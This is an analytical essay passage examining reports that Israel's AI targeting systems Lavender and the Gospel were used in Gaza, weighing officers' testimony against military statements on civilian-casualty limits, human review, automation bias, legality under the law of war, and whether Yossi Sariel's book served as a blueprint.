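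When the target is at home with his family, a guided bomb does less to protect civilians than the argument over guidance suggests. In October 2023 a guided one-ton bomb killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, while he was visiting relatives. It destroyed the three-storey building and killed 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother.

### How many civilians a strike could endanger

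The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Two officers who spoke to Abraham said that in the first weeks the military replaced this judgement with a fixed limit on civilian deaths for each strike on a junior militant. One said the limit was 20 and the other said 15. B. remembered that it was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five and later rose again. The limit of five made attacks very difficult, B. said, because whole families were at home. For strikes on senior commanders, the limit could exceed 100. B. said officers knew they would kill more than 100 civilians in the strike on the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya battalion, and another source said the army had approved about 300 civilian deaths to kill the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

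The military answered that its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike and do not allow approval by category. It said that commanders base each assessment on the information they have before the strike, and that nobody should judge the assessment by the strike's result.

Later reporting strongly supports the officers' account of the numbers. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza the limit had sometimes been five and only rarely ten or more. An order issued the next day allowed strikes to endanger a total of 500 civilians a day, and the military removed that limit two days later. Four officers involved in selecting targets said that senior generals or politicians occasionally approved strikes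 that endangered more than 100 civilians. This evidence is better than testimony alone because the newspaper reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces had followed the law. On 5 November 2023 it tightened the rules again, requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat.

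The order alone does not prove that officers stopped weighing each case, because a limit of 20 still lets an officer decide that killing a particular militant is not worth five lives. The officers who spoke to Abraham said that no such weighing took place for junior militants. A. said that the principle of proportionality "did not exist" in practice.

Any such limit also depends on an accurate count of the people in the building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team that officers routinely used a simple model to estimate this number. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and estimated from phone and Wi-Fi signals how many residents had stayed in each. Officers then assumed that the people in a given building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. A soldier told The Washington Post about a similar calculation, in which software showed a green light for a building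 if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less.

The model could badly undercount people when displaced families crowded together. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family lived in a house on the edge of Gaza City. At 25% occupancy, the model would have estimated that four people were inside. When the military struck the house on 16 November 2023, 52 people were there, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Eleven officers said the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths after a strike, which made it almost impossible for them to find out how wrong the model was. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including the Gospel, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

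### What other officers said about human review

The officers who spoke to Abraham said that for junior militants, the only human check on Lavender's choice was confirming that the person was a man, which took B. about 20 seconds. But in the December 2024 investigations, at least eight officers told Kingsley's team that the amount of checking differed from unit to unit. Some units confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough.

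The Washington Post's sources said the rules for confirming targets loosened at the start of the war. Analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and two people said the military reduced this to one. Vetting a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at times the only check was the target's sex. That person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, and objected only that the military "sometimes cut all the work".

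The military answered most fully in a June 2024 statement that set out its procedure. It says an intelligence analyst must identify every target, drawing on more than Lavender or the Gospel, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. The military told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate. It denied to The New York Times that a listing in Lavender had ever been enough under its policy, and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on it alone.

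## Where the two accounts conflict, and what the evidence shows

The military has mostly described what its procedures require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts can be true, since soldiers do not always follow procedures. But they still conflict over who made the decisions, what caused the civilian deaths and whether the strikes were lawful. There is a separate dispute, mostly among journalists and commentators, over how far Sariel's book guided any of this.

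### Did people decide?

In passages that Common Dreams reprinted, B., the officer who spoke of 20 seconds per target, said that he and his colleagues at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake. Later they relied on it and checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from the voice. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A target confirmed as a man could be bombed, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

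The military's procedure, by contrast, puts an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander between a suggestion and a strike. The IDF adds that the officers who identify targets never decide whether to strike them.

Sariel imagined 1,500 new targets a day. One person working at B.'s pace of about 20 seconds per target could review them in 8.3 hours. At an hour per target, the same review would take about 188 eight-hour shifts.

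But Sariel's number was hypothetical. In December 2023 the military said it was striking as many as 250 targets a day, and reviewing each for an hour would take about 31 eight-hour shifts. The targeting directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, so it could probably have spared an hour for every target the military struck. But at an hour each, the 37,000 people on Lavender's list at its peak would have taken 200 reviewers more than three weeks.

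By B.'s own figures, checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, which also suggests that lack of time was not the whole problem. Either other work filled the rest of his day, which would fit the military's account of a longer process, or nobody asked him to check more thoroughly. Abraham reports that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone, which supports the second explanation.

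Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without weighing the evidence independently. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned of it in The Guardian's coverage of the Gospel. Even a diligent reviewer can fall into it, because if the machine has been right nine times out of ten, he will expect it to be right again and checking will feel like wasted effort. B. recalled that the checks shrank as trust grew, as one would expect with automation bias.

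Lucy Suchman, an emeritus professor at Lancaster University, told NPR that reviewers can exercise less and less judgement as target production accelerates. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, also told NPR that analysts under pressure may accept a recommendation, right or wrong, because it makes their lives easier. Mimran is not hostile to the system, and Opinio Juris cites him and another academic, Gal Dahan, on the later checks. They say senior intelligence officers and legal advisers carry out these checks in a "target room".

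In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point, gives the best reply to the complaint about 20-second target reviews. He argues that critics have isolated one step in a series, and that nobody can judge it without knowing what came before and after. He adds that people in combat often trust their own instincts over a machine, and that commanders in particular dislike giving up control.

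A quick final check can be adequate if someone has already verified the target carefully, so 20 seconds may have been enough in units that also required an intercepted conversation or a human source. But in units where a listing in Lavender sufficed, none of the steps the officers described tested whether a particular man listed as a junior militant was one. The sample check behind the 90% figure measured the accuracy of the list as a whole, and the later assessment of collateral damage counted the people around him without checking his identity.

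The voice check was also poorly suited to catching the error that B. considered most common, a phone that had passed from one man to another, because the new user's voice would also be male. Schmitt himself writes that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a possible fighter who is not fighting at the time takes far more effort.

People made decisions at a higher level, setting the threshold, choosing the definition of a militant and approving the list. One source who defended Lavender said that for a junior militant "you're willing to take the margin of error" rather than invest time and staff. Officers made that decision once for thousands of people, whereas the military says it makes a separate decision for each.

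The military could settle much of this from its computer logs, if it kept them. They would show how long each analyst had a file open, which sources he consulted and how often he rejected a suggestion. The rejection rate would be especially useful because, if about one person in ten was wrongly marked, careful analysts should have rejected roughly one suggestion in ten. A rate near zero would support B.'s description of himself. Senior officers have also debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post.

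### Software or rules of engagement?

Few of the critics blame the software alone. In November 2023, +972 Magazine blamed looser limits on civilian casualties and wider permission to bomb non-military targets, as well as the Gospel. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, had wiped out families. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar argument to The Washington Post. The military denies that its tools added to the harm. How much each cause contributed remains unresolved.

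The software's error rate probably contributed less to civilian deaths than the attention it received would suggest. Suppose the military bombs 100 homes, 90 of real militants and 10 of men whom the software wrongly marked, and each strike also kills five relatives or neighbours. The strikes kill 510 civilians: 500 bystanders and the 10 wrongly marked men. If the software had made no errors, those 10 homes would not have been bombed and 60 of the civilians would have lived. The other 450 would still have died, because the military chose to bomb militants at home.

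Speed could matter much more. If officers working by hand had found only 20 of the 90 real militants, 20 strikes would have killed 100 civilians. The software's largest possible contribution is therefore the number of targets it supplied, and how much that mattered depends on whether the military would otherwise have run out. An analysis in Responsible Statecraft argues that it would have, because Israel exhausted its list of known fighters and military sites in earlier campaigns. According to the analysis, AI removed that limit and let Israel pursue people it would not normally have bothered with.

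The bombing in the first days of the war supports the opposite conclusion. The military bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the purpose of such attacks is to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target. Israel struck nine power targets in the whole 2021 war, when the Gospel was already in use, so the system's existence cannot explain the jump to more than a thousand. Lavender cannot explain it either, if the officers are right that the army approved its wide use only about two weeks into the war.

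A source who had taken part in earlier offensives described being asked to look for high-rises with half a floor that could be attributed to Hamas. In such a search, people have already chosen the kind of building they want to destroy and use intelligence to justify the strike. An army could do this without software, though software might speed it up.

On 5 November 2023 the Israeli military tightened its limits on civilian deaths while it still had its AI targeting software. Records of strikes before and after that date, sorted by how the military had found each target, would help separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. The comparison would need care, since by then the ground invasion had begun and many people had fled south, but it would be more useful than comparing 2023 with 2014, when both the rules and the technology were different. The Belgian research institute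 GRIP (2025) is therefore a little too pessimistic in concluding that the destruction might have been the same without AI but that nobody can say, because there is no alternative war to compare.

### Was the law broken?

The Israeli military reportedly allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If this was true, many Israeli strikes would be disproportionate and therefore war crimes, said Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, according to The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza*. His objection would apply equally to a target list that officers had drawn up by hand.

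Rainer Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock criticize the system itself. In a paper for FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, they describe Lavender's function as "automating civilian harm" and argue that Israel's use of it violates the law of war. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) explain the general reasoning in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, which requires time to question the information. Fast systems remove that time and leave people to approve what appears on the screen. Woodcock and Dorsey also fear that routine rapid approval will change what counts as reasonable conduct, weakening the legal standard along with the practice.

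Their main example is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. In their reading, AI did not necessarily create the error, but it helped turn an outdated record into an attack before anyone corrected it. The example supports their point about speed, but it is not direct evidence of what happened in Gaza.

Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in the Gospel or Lavender. Both can bring an analyst information he would otherwise miss and free time for a closer look. He even thinks that failing to use such tools might sometimes violate the duty to take precautions. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, likewise leaves the decision to a person, because the legal standard is what a reasonable human commander would do. It adds that, until data show otherwise, AI may turn out to help armies obey the law. That caution is fair, but the military holds most of the data needed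 to test whether AI does help.

Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the Israeli military uses the tools and that he considers them in the abstract. He accepts the military's description of Lavender as a database with no predictive function, which the officers and several of The Washington Post's sources contradict. If they are right, his defence of Lavender needs revision. His broader claim, that a lawful tool can be used unlawfully and that one has to examine the attacks, would still hold, and Saul's criticism is compatible with it.

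The bombing of a junior militant's home raises all the main rules at once. Under the rule of distinction, the military may attack a member of Hamas's armed wing whatever his rank, even while he sleeps. Civil defence workers are civilians, and police officers ordinarily are too. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender is not such a weapon but points out that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The law does not set a percentage for how much doubt is too much. A high Lavender rating means that a man resembles known militants, and a reasonable commander would want to know what else connects him to the armed wing.

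If the man is a militant, the attacker must still take feasible precautions, including in choosing when and where to strike. The officer A. told Abraham that the military bombed homes "as a first option" because it was much easier. If the military could have struck the same man on the road, convenience is a poor reason for waiting until he was with his children. If it could find him nowhere else, striking him away from home may not have been feasible, and the strike's legality depends on proportionality.

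The law sets no fixed ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage, so a limit of 15 or 20 is not unlawful in itself. But if officers treated the limit as permission, as some of them say, they skipped the judgement that the law requires. The advantage of killing a junior fighter is usually small, so killing 15 civilians to kill one would probably rarely be proportionate.

Proportionality depends on what the commander expected, so a terrible result does not prove a violation. One of +972's sources claimed that "we know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". If so, commanders would find it hard to claim that the civilian harm surprised them. Later evidence about crude occupancy estimates suggests that the military knew much less than the source thought. That might help a commander who relied on an estimate in good faith, but it would count against a military that kept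 using the method without checking its results.

The military insists that its rules forbade relying on Lavender alone. This matters less for Israel's responsibility than for the individual analyst's because, as Schmitt notes, a state is responsible for what its soldiers do even when they exceed their authority.

Outsiders do not have the files needed to judge whether a given strike was lawful. Those files would record the evidence of the target's identity, the number of civilians expected to be harmed, the alternatives considered and the advantage the commander hoped to gain. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Gaza: Israeli Military’s Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* that it had not been possible to document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other methods.

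### Was the book a blueprint?

Abraham quotes Sariel's complaint about the human bottleneck and then writes that a machine to relieve it "actually exists". Many readers concluded that Sariel had published the plan for Lavender, but the book's main example is closer to the Gospel.

| | The book's targets machine | The Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | Places where launchers may be hidden | Buildings and other structures | People, by the officers' account; the military calls it a database |
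| Data | Images, phones, contacts, social media, information on the battlefield and population | Many intelligence collections, including satellite images | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's people, say the officers; existing intelligence, says the military |
| Accuracy accepted | "70% or 80% match", undefined | No published figure | 90% in a sample check, say the officers |
| Human role | Investigators and machine decide together | An analyst examines each suggestion, though officers describe haste | From 20 seconds to hours, say various officers; independent examination, says the military |

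The similarities to Lavender are nevertheless considerable. All three of Sariel's examples of weak features reappear in descriptions of Lavender's ratings. He wanted to speed up both the search for targets and their approval, and B. described fast approval.

The book's second case study, on lone attackers, resembles Lavender more than the launcher example does, because the machine in it identifies people. But Sariel did not offer it as a way to choose targets for air strikes.

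The chronology suggests that the targeting programme came before the book. The Guardian dates the targeting directorate to 2019, two years before publication. RUSI explains that the military created it to build up a bank of targets before a war, because it had run short of them in earlier ones. The military first used the Gospel in operations in May 2021, three months after Sariel took command. The Jerusalem Post, summarising The Washington Post's investigation, refers to a decade-long history of development. Sariel was probably describing something that Israeli intelligence was already building, and arguing for more of it. He may have helped to build it in earlier posts, but the book would then be a product of the programme.

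Many of the similarities could also come from a shared problem. Sariel complained that the connection between intelligence staff and the forces that fire was slow. In November 2023 the military said it was sending targets directly to commanders' phones through an app called Pillar of Fire. Any army that found targets faster than it could pass them on would want something similar, whether or not its officers had read the book.

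The reported timing of strikes was almost the reverse of what Sariel proposed. He meant his "targets in context" to spare families, whereas the system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly signalled that a man had joined his family. The same kind of data can serve either purpose, but Sariel's humanitarian argument would not lead to a policy of bombing families at night.

"The Human-Machine Team" is much better evidence than an outsider's book would be, because its author commanded Unit 8200. It shows that he wanted machines to supply very large numbers of targets and regarded human approval as an obstacle. He also raised the moral danger in the book, so the unit's leadership could hardly say later that it had never considered the question.

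Most of this follows from Sariel's post, which Haaretz had published in 2021. His name adds little beyond making it possible to trace his career and hold him to his public statements. Neither the post nor the name can show that he commissioned Lavender, chose its threshold or approved the 20-second check. Operational commanders, not Unit 8200, authorised the strikes. Dated design documents would show when work on Lavender began, who ordered it and whether its developers had chosen its features before Sariel wrote his book.
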